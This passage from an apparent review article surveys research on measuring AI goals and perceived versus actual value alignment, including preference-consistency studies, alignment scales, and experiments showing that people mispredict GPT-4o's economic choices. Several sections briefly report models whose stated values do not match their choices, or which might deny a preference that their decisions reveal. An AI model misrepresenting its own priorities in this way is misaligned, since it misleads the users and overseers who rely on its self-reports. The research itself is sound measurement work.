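Yamin, Tang and colleagues studied decisions much like the doctor's in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers they worked out which penalties for false alarms, missed illness and deferral best explained each model's decisions, and compared them with the penalties the model reported. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis problems.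 The decisions were fairly consistent, but all the models had difficulty describing the penalties behind them.

The models also had trouble using costs specified in the prompt. This matters more for users, because a doctor who types "19 to 1" into the prompt has good reason to think the model will use it. However, the method assumes that the probability a model reports is its real belief, and that assumption failed in the doctor's case. Yamin and colleagues found that asking for probabilities in other ways did not change the results significantly, but all of these ways still relied on what the model reported.

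### How far choices depend on the question

If a model has lasting goals, its choices should be consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. They also fitted a score to each outcome, and these scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, in a test where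 the models had to do what they chose.

A model can rank options consistently even if its preferences are very weak. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, though it might deny this if asked directly. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries using two rating scales. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

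Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the forced choice produced the apparent bias. But the neutral answer could also be the denial that Mazeika and colleagues described, and the bias could return whenever the model has to choose, as it would have to when allocating scarce medicine. A user who believes that GPT-4o values all these lives equally is therefore right about what it says when it can stay neutral, but may be wrong about how it would allocate medicine, which neither experiment tested.

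Smaller changes in presentation also affect models' answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and varied whether the answer options ran from most to least or the reverse, and whether the models replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In another test, models rated cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles. The style they favoured changed when they had to give reasons before rating, and when they played a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

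In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed that the answer options given to a model can greatly change how well its stated values match its choices. They ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, using the model's abstract comparisons of the values and its choices of action in 3,000 dilemmas. They then correlated the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2 when it had to pick a side in both tasks. Its score rose to about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many scores fell to around zero or below, partly because so few definite choices remained to rank the values from. Putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas did not reliably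 bring its choices into line with that ranking.

### Goal-directedness and internal states

Even a model with consistent preferences may not work very hard towards a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal they have been given. The measure is:

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance the model's abilities allow − random performance)

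In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was imprecise. The researchers worked out what a model was capable of by testing each skill separately, for example by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm and the model's measuring ability would let it reach 18 cm, but it reaches only 17 cm. It has gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random choice, so it scores 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

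Most of the eight models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the measure distinguishes between lacking a skill and not fully applying it, which users can easily confuse when a model does a poor job. Neither means that the model is working towards something the user would object to.

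*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines another source of failure, mistaken beliefs. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid to a goal square, and the researchers trained a small classifier to decode the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. This suggests that many failures came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, with only four possible moves, some matches would occur by chance, and the model's moves overall fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

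In grids that contained a key but no door, the same model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A user who had asked it only to reach the square would have been right about its main goal but would not have expected these detours.

For a realist, a state read out of a model must also cause the model's behaviour. In early attempts by Arghal and colleagues, changing the internal activity at a single layer did not alter the model's moves. Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success when they asked a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to write programs with two to four steps. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier parts of a text) whose output encoded the next step before the model began to write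 it. When they copied this output from the model's work on a Python program into its work on a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same step in C++, using different code.

The model seems to have kept rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far. It did not hold one goal state while it worked. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what 250 of the attention heads involved read from the task description, the model switched to the other task's step about 94% of the time. They conclude that the model's internal states count as goals on Fodor's account, but not on accounts that require an agent to keep a single state until it achieves the goal.

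The prompt had spelled out all of these coding goals. The researchers also tried their method on a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. A user wrote that they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do. Before the model answered, the readout described advice to take drastic action, while the original model's readout was milder. This is closer to detecting a goal that the user never stated, but the evidence is a few examples, and the readouts did not always match what the model then wrote.

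### What a study can use as the actual goal

For most studies of users, the best evidence of a model's goal is what it chooses when it has to act on the choice. Those choices affect the user, and they are what the user's belief is supposed to predict. They are also relevant under all three philosophical views. Dennett's view defines goals by how well they predict such choices, a realist can treat the choices as evidence of a cause, and under the third view the choices describe the role the model is playing. Researchers should test situations that the user's belief is about, including some in which rival goals would lead to different choices. They should also vary the wording, allow neutral answers where a real task would, and check what the model believes about each situation so that they don't mistake an error for a goal.

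A model's statements about its values are predictions that can be checked against its choices. When several goals fit those choices, the model's internal states can help distinguish between them, if changing those states changes its behavior. The developer's intention should be compared separately, because the model's behavior can differ from it.

When a system's choices change with the wording, a study should report a range. Suppose the doctor's model estimates risk correctly but gives appointments starting at 5% risk under some wordings and at 20% under others. It then weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary appointment at between 4 to 1 and 19 to 1. A doctor would be wrong to think the ratio is 99 to 1, as the developer intended, or that it is always 19 to 1. A study that used only one wording might have scored the second belief as accurate.

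## How perceived and actual agreement are measured

The doctor in the last section believed the model weighed a missed illness at 19 to 1. Few users could state their beliefs that precisely, so researchers usually ask them how well a system seems to share their priorities. Until recently, each research team wrote its own questions, which made studies hard to compare.

### Asking users for their impression

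Hegemann and colleagues built the Perceived Value Alignment Scale so that studies could use the same questions. Hegemann and colleagues arrived at its 13 statements as follows:

1. They collected 1,429 statements from 79 publications on topics such as teamwork and shared understanding. With a language model's help, they reworded the statements to fit any AI system.
2. They removed duplicates, statements that were off the subject and statements that suited only one kind of use. This left 274.
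3. Seven experts in value alignment or questionnaire design rated how relevant each statement was. The researchers kept the 106 that scored above the midpoint on average.
4. About 600 people each saw one of six scenarios and rated all 106 statements. One scenario had an autonomous car, for example, and another a care robot that enforced health goals against its user's will.
5. The researchers looked for groups of statements whose answers rose and fell together, a method called factor analysis. They settled on two groups and kept the 15 statements that clearly belonged to only one.
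6. They tested these on about 260 new people and dropped two more, one because it nearly duplicated another statement and one because it fitted its group poorly.

Eight of the remaining statements form the *value understanding* factor, which measures whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user. For example, one says the system "can put itself in my shoes", and another says it "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five form the *value manifestation* factor, which measures whether the system's actions reflect what matters to the user. All five are complaints, such as that the system "led me away from what I wanted".

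Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher subtracts each complaint's rating from 6, averages the statements within each factor, and then averages the two factors. If the thesis supervisor read the refusal sent to the student and gave every understanding statement a 2 and every complaint a 5, the factor scores would be 2 and 1, and the overall score would be 1.5. A supervisor who had seen only the earlier refusals might have given the same assistant a 4 or 5.

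The answers within each factor were highly consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency for which 0.70 is the usual minimum acceptable value, was 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation. A six-statement short form correlated at 0.96 with the full scale, though Hegemann and colleagues tested it on the same data they had used to choose its statements.

To test whether the scale distinguishes better aligned systems from worse aligned ones, the researchers showed each of 658 people one of four scenarios. In one pair, a car either waited for oncoming traffic before turning left or made a risky turn. In the other, a travel agent chatbot either planned a cheap trip to London, England, or picked London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The manifestation scores differed by 0.81 standard deviations for the cars and 0.96 for the travel agents. A gap of 0.81 means that the average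 rater of the careful car gave a higher score than about 79% of those who rated the risky one. The understanding scores differed less, by 0.24 and 0.45.

These contrasts do not establish that the scale measures a system's goals rather than its skill. A chatbot that books a trip to the wrong London has probably made a mistake, while one that ignores the budget seems more likely to have different priorities. Understanding and manifestation correlated with overall trust at 0.60 and 0.64, respectively. Of the parts of the trust questionnaire, the one on reliability and competence correlated most strongly with manifestation, at 0.67. Hegemann and colleagues had predicted this because both concern good outcomes, but it also means a car could score badly for driving poorly even if its priorities exactly matched the driver's. A better test would compare two equally skilled systems with different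 priorities. It would also measure the raters' own priorities, since someone late for a flight might want the risky turn.

The split into two factors may also partly reflect how the statements are worded. Every understanding statement is positive and every manifestation statement is negative, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on understanding and low on manifestation. The only positive statement about manifestation, that the user can influence the system's decisions, was the one that fitted poorly. Two standard statistical rules suggested six or eight factors, but the researchers chose two by looking at a plot. The scale also does not separate values, goals and preferences, although its definition of alignment includes all three.

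Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might one day use the scale to train AI systems, with either users or another model answering for them. They warn that this could teach a system to seem understanding without making it better at grasping what users care about. They therefore recommend pairing the scale with behavioral measures that do not depend on the user's impression, and rechecking its validity once developers have used it for training.

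### Comparing weights and choices

Researchers can measure actual agreement by comparing how a person and a system weigh outcomes, or what each would do. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah developed measures of both kinds for systems with a known reward function. They first proposed four assessments in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), to check how well an explanation had taught someone what a robot was pursuing. These compare the person's belief about the robot's reward function with the real one, so they measure how accurate that belief is. The same comparisons measure actual agreement if the researcher replaces that belief with the person's own priorities.

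Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), presented four metrics of agreement between a person's reward function and an agent's. They are meant to work even without direct access to the person's true reward function. Sanneman tested them in an experiment with people and found by factor analysis that they measured two things: *feature alignment*, which is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and *policy alignment*, which is how similar their courses of action are.

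Comparing weights and comparing choices can give different results, as the earlier example of routes to work shows. The car with weights of 70 for safety and 10 for speed is 20 points away from the driver's 50 and 10, yet it takes the same roads. A driver with weights of 31 and 10 and a car with 29 and 10 are only 2 points apart, but one takes the coast road and the other the motorway, because the choice changes at a ratio of three to one. Comparing only weights can therefore make a harmless difference look serious. But a driver and car that take the same roads now may choose differently when a new road opens, and comparing only their current choices can miss this.

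Comparisons of choices must also account for ties. Brown and colleagues define exact alignment as requiring the robot's best actions to be best for the person too, but not the reverse. Suppose a driver is indifferent between the coast road and the motorway, and the car always prefers the coast road. The car is aligned with the driver. If instead the car is indifferent and the driver prefers the coast road, the car is not aligned, because it might take the motorway. So agreement between a person and a machine that acts for them can be one-way, unlike agreement between two people in the coorientation model.

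In the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people understood reward functions less well when the functions had more features. Giving people the reward function directly improved their understanding at every level of complexity, although full information was associated with a higher workload. A driver's accuracy score for a car with two goals is therefore a poor guide to how well the same driver would understand a car with ten. For developers who write reward functions, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers another measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of whole courses of behavior with the ranking a reward function produces.

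### Comparing lists of values

Language models have no reward function for researchers to read, so many studies compare lists of values instead. In *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), 112 people from seven countries rated 56 values, such as equality, wealth and national security, in one of four settings, such as healthcare. Five language models also rated the values for each country and setting, and the researchers averaged each model's answers over eight wordings.

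The researchers compared the two sets of ratings in two ways. The *alignment distance* is the absolute difference between the average human rating and the model's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the *alignment rate*, they reduced each rating to agree or disagree and calculated an F1 score. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average alignment rate across the seven countries (0.529), and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest (0.405).

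Shen and colleagues coded "disagree" as 1, so their alignment rate, an F1 score, again leaves out values that both sides accept. A rate of 0.529 therefore does not mean that people and the model agreed on 53% of values. Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of the same ones. The F1 score is 2 × 8 ÷ (10 + 20), or about 0.53. But they also accept 34 of the same values, so they agree on 42 of 56, or 75%.

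The distance can give a different impression from the rate because it reflects how far apart the ratings are. If people average 0.51 on a value and a model gives it 0.49, the distance is tiny, but the pair counts as a mismatch in the rate. For DeepSeek-R1 and the participants in Germany, most distances were below 0.1, while the alignment rate was 0.685.

Neither score measures how far a model shares a particular user's values, because the researchers compared the model with the average of only four participants for each combination of country and setting. If two of them strongly favored a value and two strongly opposed it, a neutral model would match the average perfectly while differing greatly from each of the four people.

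Participants also said which values an AI assistant *should* uphold, which can differ from the values they hold themselves. Many considered religious devotion and wealth irrelevant to AI, a view that a devout person could easily hold. Their answers were compared with the models' statements about values, which do not always match the models' choices. The result is good evidence that these statements often differ from what people want of an AI. For example, people frequently endorsed national security, which the models largely rejected.

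### Conflict within a population

A system that serves several people may agree with some and not others. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, therefore measure misalignment across a whole population of people and AI systems. They ask how likely it is that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals on a given matter. In the simplest version, each member has at most one goal, any two different goals conflict, and members with no goal conflict with nobody. If *N* is the size of the population and *nᵢ* is the number of members with goal *i*, then:

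misalignment = 2 × (the sum of *nᵢ* × *nⱼ* over every pair of different goals) ÷ *N*²

Suppose nine staff members and an AI scheduling system at a clinic disagree about who should get the last appointment of the day. Six want to give it to the patient who has waited longest, three want to give it to the sickest patient, and the system picks whoever needs the shortest visit. Misalignment is 2 × (6 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.54. If the system adopted the majority's goal, misalignment would fall to 2 × (7 × 3) ÷ 100 = 0.42. Most of the conflict is among the staff, and changing the system's goal would not remove it.

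The formula understates conflict between one user and one system. If their goals are completely opposed, it gives 2 × 1 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.5, although the two are certain to conflict. This happens because dividing by *N*² includes the chance of picking the same member twice, while Kierans and colleagues describe picking two different members. They accept that the measure never reaches 1 and mention that researchers can rescale it.

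A more serious problem arises when the score includes weights for how much each party cares about a goal. In one example, a car and a pedestrian share the goal of avoiding a collision with each other. The car's weight is 0.50 and the pedestrian's is 0.90, so the misalignment score is their average, 0.70. But by the paper's own definition, a goal never conflicts with itself. If the car cared as much as the pedestrian, the score would rise to 0.90. The difference between the weights, 0.40, would be a more sensible measure because it falls to zero when both care equally. Across the example's eight kinds of incident, such as running a red light, the average difference is 0.255. This happens to be almost the same as the published overall score of 0.254, so the total can look plausible even though the formula is wrong for individual goals.

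The paper scores each matter separately, which is more useful for studies of users. For example, a shop's recommendation system helps a working parent buy the usual groceries quickly, which suits both the parent and the shop. Late one night, it leads the same parent to buy a pile of discounted holiday goods, which the parent regrets and returns at the shop's expense. The parent could be right to think that the system shares their goals for groceries and wrong to think so for everything else.

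### When correlation and distance disagree

A score on the Perceived Value Alignment Scale does not stand for any particular amount of agreement. Hegemann and colleagues say that scores are only for comparing systems, conditions or points in time, because there are no norms for what counts as high. So if users give a model 4.2 out of 5 and its alignment rate in ValueCompass is 0.5, we can't conclude that they overestimate how far it shares their values. A researcher could test whether users rank several systems in the same order as a measure of actual agreement does. But to say how wrong users are about one system, the researcher would have to measure perceived and actual agreement on the same goals, using the same scale.

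Even then, the result depends on how the researcher compares the ratings. Suppose a driver and a car rate the importance of four outcomes from 0 to 5:

| | Safety | Comfort | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Car | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation is 1, because the car's ratings rise and fall exactly as the driver's do. The distance is 4, because each of the car's ratings is 1 point lower than the driver's. If the ratings work as weights, the driver and the car will sometimes choose differently despite the perfect correlation. The driver would choose 3 extra units of energy saving over 1 of speed (3 points against 2), while the car, which gives energy saving no weight, would choose the speed (1 against 0).

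Distance can also be misleading. If another car used a longer scale and had weights of 10, 8, 4 and 2, it would be 12 points from the driver but make all the same choices, because each of its weights is double the driver's. Asking people to divide 100 points, as in the earlier example of the two cars, avoids this problem because the total is fixed.

Distance measures also differ in how much weight they give large gaps. Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, proposed adding up the squared differences. For the car in the table, this also gives 4. If a car differed from the driver only on safety, with a rating of 1 instead of 5, the ordinary distance would still be 4, but the squared version would be 16. The squared version suits cases where one large disagreement is worse than several small ones, as is probably true for safety. Cronbach and Gleser also warned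 that similarity is meaningful only on specified dimensions, and that reducing two profiles to one index loses information.

### Why a single difference score misleads

Researchers often want to know what effects misjudging agreement has, such as whether people who overestimate their agreement with an AI system rely on it more. The obvious method is to subtract actual from perceived agreement and test whether the difference predicts reliance. Edwards (2001), in *Ten Difference Score Myths*, reviews the problems with this method in organizational research, where it was common for decades.

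One problem is that a difference can predict something when only one of its two parts matters. Four invented users show how:

| User | Perceived agreement | Actual agreement | Overestimate | Hours of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 60 | 20 | 8 |
| Ben | 80 | 20 | 60 | 8 |
| Chloe | 40 | 60 | −20 | 4 |
| Dev | 40 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

Use depends entirely on perceived agreement. Ana and Ben use the system equally, although its goals are much closer to Ana's. The overestimate still correlates with use at 0.71, which could be misread as evidence that being wrong about the system leads people to use it more. Edwards describes a real case of this mistake in research on job satisfaction, where many studies subtracted what employees had expected from what they experienced and concluded that satisfaction came from met expectations. Later studies that kept the two measures separate found that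 satisfaction depended on the experience, whatever people had expected.

Difference scores also tend to be less reliable than the measures they are computed from, at least when those measures are positively correlated. If perceived and actual agreement each have a reliability of 0.9, have equal variance and correlate at 0.7, the reliability of their difference is (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 0.67. As people judge a system more accurately, the correlation rises and measurement noise accounts for more of the variation in the difference scores.

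Sorting people by whether they overestimate agreement, underestimate it or judge it accurately loses further information. Edwards reports that splitting a normally distributed difference into three equal groups cuts the variance it explains by about 26%. This reduces statistical power about as much as discarding 28% of the participants would.

Edwards objects that asking people how close the system's goals are to theirs only moves the subtraction into their heads, and that they may not subtract at all. In data from a 1989 study, people had rated how much they had of 13 features of their jobs, how much they wanted, and the gap between the two. The first two ratings typically explained only 28% of the variation in the reported gap. The objection also applies to the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, on which users report whether the system "prefers a different outcome than I do". Their answers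 may reflect a general feeling about the system as well as a comparison of two goals.

Edwards's alternative is polynomial regression, which keeps both measures in the analysis. If *X* is perceived agreement, *Y* is actual agreement and *Z* is the outcome, such as hours of use, the researcher fits:

*Z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* + *b*₂*Y* + *b*₃*X*² + *b*₄*XY* + *b*₅*Y*²

Each theory about the difference then implies a pattern in the coefficients that can be tested against the data. If use rises with the overestimate, *b*₁ should be positive, *b*₂ should be equally large but negative, and *b*₃, *b*₄ and *b*₅ should be zero. For the four users, *b*₁ is 0.1 and *b*₂ is 0, so this theory doesn't fit them. If use depends on the squared error, *b*₁ and *b*₂ should be zero, *b*₃ and *b*₅ should be equal, and *b*₄ should be −2 times their value. The Change Lab's *Foundations of Response Surface Analysis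 for Congruence Hypothesis* (2025) shows how to draw the fitted equation as a surface over the two measures, which makes these patterns easier to see.

This critique is weaker when a study only measures how wrong people are, because the study doesn't use the error to explain anything else. Such a study should still publish both perceived and actual agreement, because an average overestimate of 20 points could come from users who think every system agrees with them or from a system whose goals are unusually different from its users'.

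### What a study of accuracy has to collect

To measure how accurately people judge agreement, a study needs three things for the same outcomes in the same situation: the person's priorities, the person's estimate of the AI's priorities, and the AI's actual priorities. For example, a driver could divide 100 points among the outcomes according to their own priorities, then divide them again as they think the car would. The researcher would estimate the car's own division from its choices.

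Asking people about their own priorities before they see the system act is sensible, because watching it might change their answers. A standard questionnaire can measure these priorities, as in a month-long chatbot study by Yun and colleagues. But the questionnaire must cover the outcomes at stake in the task. Otherwise, the researcher will have to guess how a general value such as benevolence applies to, for example, a left turn in a driving task.

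People who find it hard to assign weights can predict choices instead, as they do in experiments that report relative prediction accuracy. Suppose someone faces 20 dilemmas with two options each, says what they would choose, and predicts what an AI system will choose. They predict 15 correctly. That looks like good judgment, but if the system made the same choice as the person in 14 of the dilemmas, someone who simply assumed that it always agreed with them would have got 14 right. The researcher should therefore separate the dilemmas by whether the two agreed:

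| | Dilemmas | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The system chose as the person did | 14 | 12 |
| The system chose differently | 6 | 3 |

This person judged correctly 86% of the time when the system agreed with them, but did no better than chance when it didn't.

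## Experiments on predicting what an AI would choose

People might predict an AI system's choices by assuming that it would choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026; first released in 2025) tests this with money at stake. It measures perceived and actual agreement on the same problems, using choices as a proxy for goals.

### Nine choices and a chatbot's answers

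In January 2025, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant first made nine choices on their own behalf, for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Two were wagers at stated odds. In another, participants stated how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. In four others, they decided how much of an allotment of tokens to give to a randomly chosen stranger. In two of these four, the stranger got double or half of what the participant gave. The last two choices were games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 10 tokens and gives the other player 20. In the guessing game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins 5,000 tokens.

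Participants then learned that an AI chatbot had answered the same questions for a human user. They could read its instructions, which mentioned that the user was busy and might receive tokens depending on the answer, but not what the user cared about. For each question, participants predicted the chatbot's average answer and earned 100 tokens if they came within 10% of it. The chatbot was GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, but participants did not know which model it was. It had to reply with only a number or letter, without reasoning first. The researchers calculated its average answer by weighting each possible answer by the probability the model gave it.

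The chatbot knew nothing about any participant, so each question had the same correct prediction for everyone. This makes it possible to detect two separate errors. One is *anthropomorphic projection*, where the average prediction is too close to the average human choice. The other is *self-projection*, where participants who choose differently each expect the chatbot to choose as they do.

### How close the predictions came

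To measure the first error, He and colleagues used a score called relative prediction accuracy. It compares people's average choice, their average prediction of the AI's choice, and the AI's actual average choice.

relative prediction accuracy = 1 − (distance from prediction to AI's choice) ÷ (distance from prediction to AI's choice + distance from prediction to people's choice)

The score is 1 if people predict the AI's average choice exactly, 0 if they predict the average human choice, and 0.5 if their prediction is equally far from both. When sharing 100 tokens, people gave 27.3 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 31.7, but it gave 48.9. The prediction was 17.2 tokens from the chatbot's choice and 4.4 from people's own, so the score is 1 − 17.2 ÷ (17.2 + 4.4), or 0.20. This means the difference participants predicted was, on average, about a fifth of the actual difference.

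| Task | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 tokens (35% chance to triple it) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Wager from 200 tokens (50% chance of 2.5 times as much) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 |
| Tokens in 60 days as good as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 |
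| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Number in the guessing game | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and their 95% confidence intervals were all entirely below 0.5. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis, formula and sample size in *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025). They had also committed to dropping any task in which the AI's average choice nearly equaled people's, because sampling noise would then dominate the score, but no task met that condition.

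The score does not reflect whether people predicted the direction of the difference correctly, which matters for the first wager. People expected the chatbot to bet more than they themselves bet, but it bet far less. The score of 0.15 suggests that they noticed a little of the difference, even though they predicted the wrong direction. In the other eight tasks, the average prediction was in the right direction.

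A high score can also come from luck. The researchers put the same questions to three other models. In the 100-token sharing task, the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave 31.4 tokens, so the predictions that scored 0.20 for GPT-4o score 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 88.9 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. Five of the 27 scores for these three models were above 0.5, all for the two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

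Participants knew only that they were predicting "an AI chatbot", and no single number would have been right for all four models, so some error was reasonable. But not knowing which model they faced doesn't explain all of it. The four models gave 42.3 tokens on average, and the score is still only 0.29 when predictions are compared with that average.

### Expecting an AI to choose as oneself

Participants differed widely. In the 100-token sharing task, the standard deviation of their gifts was almost 26 tokens. For each task, He and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a participant's guess about the chatbot from that participant's own choice. If everyone knew what the chatbot would do, the slope would be zero, because the right answer is the same for every participant.

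All nine slopes were positive, from 0.15 to 0.49. The slope for sharing 100 tokens was 0.35, so a participant who gave 10 tokens more than another expected the chatbot to give about 3.5 more. The lowest slope was for the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators predicted a cooperation rate about 15 percentage points higher than defectors did.

To test whether participants were just remembering their earlier answers and using them as a starting point, the researchers included a tenth prediction, about sharing 200 tokens, which participants had never faced as a choice. Participants' gifts in the other sharing tasks still predicted their guesses. Measured as shares of the endowment, the slope was 0.42 from the 100-token task and 0.44 from the 300-token task, at least as steep as when participants made predictions about those tasks themselves. Their gifts explained 10% to 18% of the variation in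 guesses, while their wagers explained at most 4%. So participants seem to have projected their own generosity onto the chatbot, with little influence from their willingness to gamble. Someone could still have remembered giving a third and applied that fraction to the new amount, but this would also be a way of expecting the chatbot to share as they do.

These slopes are probably too low, because a single choice is a noisy measure of what someone prefers, and this noise lowers the estimated slope. Correcting for it in the wagers and sharing tasks, using each participant's choices in related tasks, raised the slopes to between 0.41 and 0.55.

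Both errors could have a single cause if people started from a correct idea of the AI's choice and shifted it toward their own. Someone who gave 40% of the weight to their own choice and 60% to the AI's would have a slope of 0.4 and a score of 0.6. The slope and the score would add up to 1 for any weights. In the experiment, their sum was between 0.28 and 0.60, so self-projection alone cannot explain how close the predictions were to the human average.

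### Predicting other people

People make a similar error about each other, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. People who make a given choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who choose differently. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of the other participants instead of a chatbot's. The slopes ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. On average across tasks, the slope for the chatbot was 0.87 times the slope for people, so participants projected their own choices onto both to a similar extent.

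Yet their average predictions about people were far more accurate. In the 100-token sharing task, the new participants gave 20.1 tokens on average and predicted 23.9, an error of 3.8 tokens, compared with an error of 17.2 in predictions about GPT-4o. In the prisoner's dilemma, 55% cooperated and the average prediction was 56%. Generous participants guessed too high about others and selfish ones too low, so their errors largely cancelled out. People who judge a chatbot by their own choices are wrong on average when its choices are far from the human average. The two groups of participants differed somewhat (their average ages were 37 and 44), so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

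Self-projection can be reasonable. If people consider every rate of cooperation equally likely and treat their own choice as one observation, then by Bayes' rule a cooperator should expect two-thirds of others to cooperate and a defector one-third, a gap of 33 percentage points. The gaps in the experiments were smaller, at 22 points for people and 15 for the chatbot. But reasonable guesses can still be wrong, since if two users with opposite priorities each expect the same chatbot to share theirs, at least one is mistaken.

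### Experience with AI

He and colleagues found no clear sign that people who use AI more project less, as they should if people project because they know little about AI. Among participants who used generative AI at least two days a week, the slope was 0.06 lower, compared with a typical slope of about 0.4. That difference could easily be chance, and the data make a reduction of more than 0.16 unlikely. People who had ever used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who had not. Frequent users' predictions were also no more accurate. The typical error was over 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and theirs differed from other people's by about a tenth of a point.

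Errors were about 15% smaller among the 11% of participants who copied text from the page during the study, perhaps because some of them asked a chatbot. Leaving them out lowered the accuracy scores slightly and barely changed the slopes.

People may learn little from ordinary use about the choices in this experiment, since few users see how a chatbot would divide money with a stranger. Feedback on the task itself might help more. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) studied how people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in grammar, travel and image tasks. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by one estimate only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. They also delegated more decisions to the AI when they believed it was more accurate, so a mistaken belief that changes slowly can affect many decisions.

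### Why a better aligned AI can leave users worse off

He and colleagues modeled mathematically how such mistakes affect delegation. In one of their examples, a person is deciding how much to give to a charity. The right amount depends on how effective the charity is, which the person does not know. They can give their usual amount, let an AI decide, or study the charity's accounts and then give exactly the right amount.

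The loss from a wrong amount is the square of its distance from the right one, and studying the accounts has a cost that varies from case to case. Take the average loss from giving the usual amount as 1. The AI knows how effective the charity is but always gives too much, and the size of this excess is its bias. If the user perceives only half the bias, two versions of the AI compare as follows:

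| | Bias of 2.1 | Bias of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the user expects from delegating | 1.05² = 1.10 | 0.95² = 0.90 |
| When the user delegates | Never | When studying the accounts would cost more than 0.90 |
| Real loss from delegating | 2.1² = 4.41 | 1.9² = 3.61 |

Delegating to the more biased AI looks worse to the user than giving the usual amount, so the user ignores that AI and never loses more than 1. Delegating to the less biased AI looks slightly better than giving the usual amount, so the user sometimes delegates and loses 3.61 each time. A user who saw the full bias would never delegate to either version.

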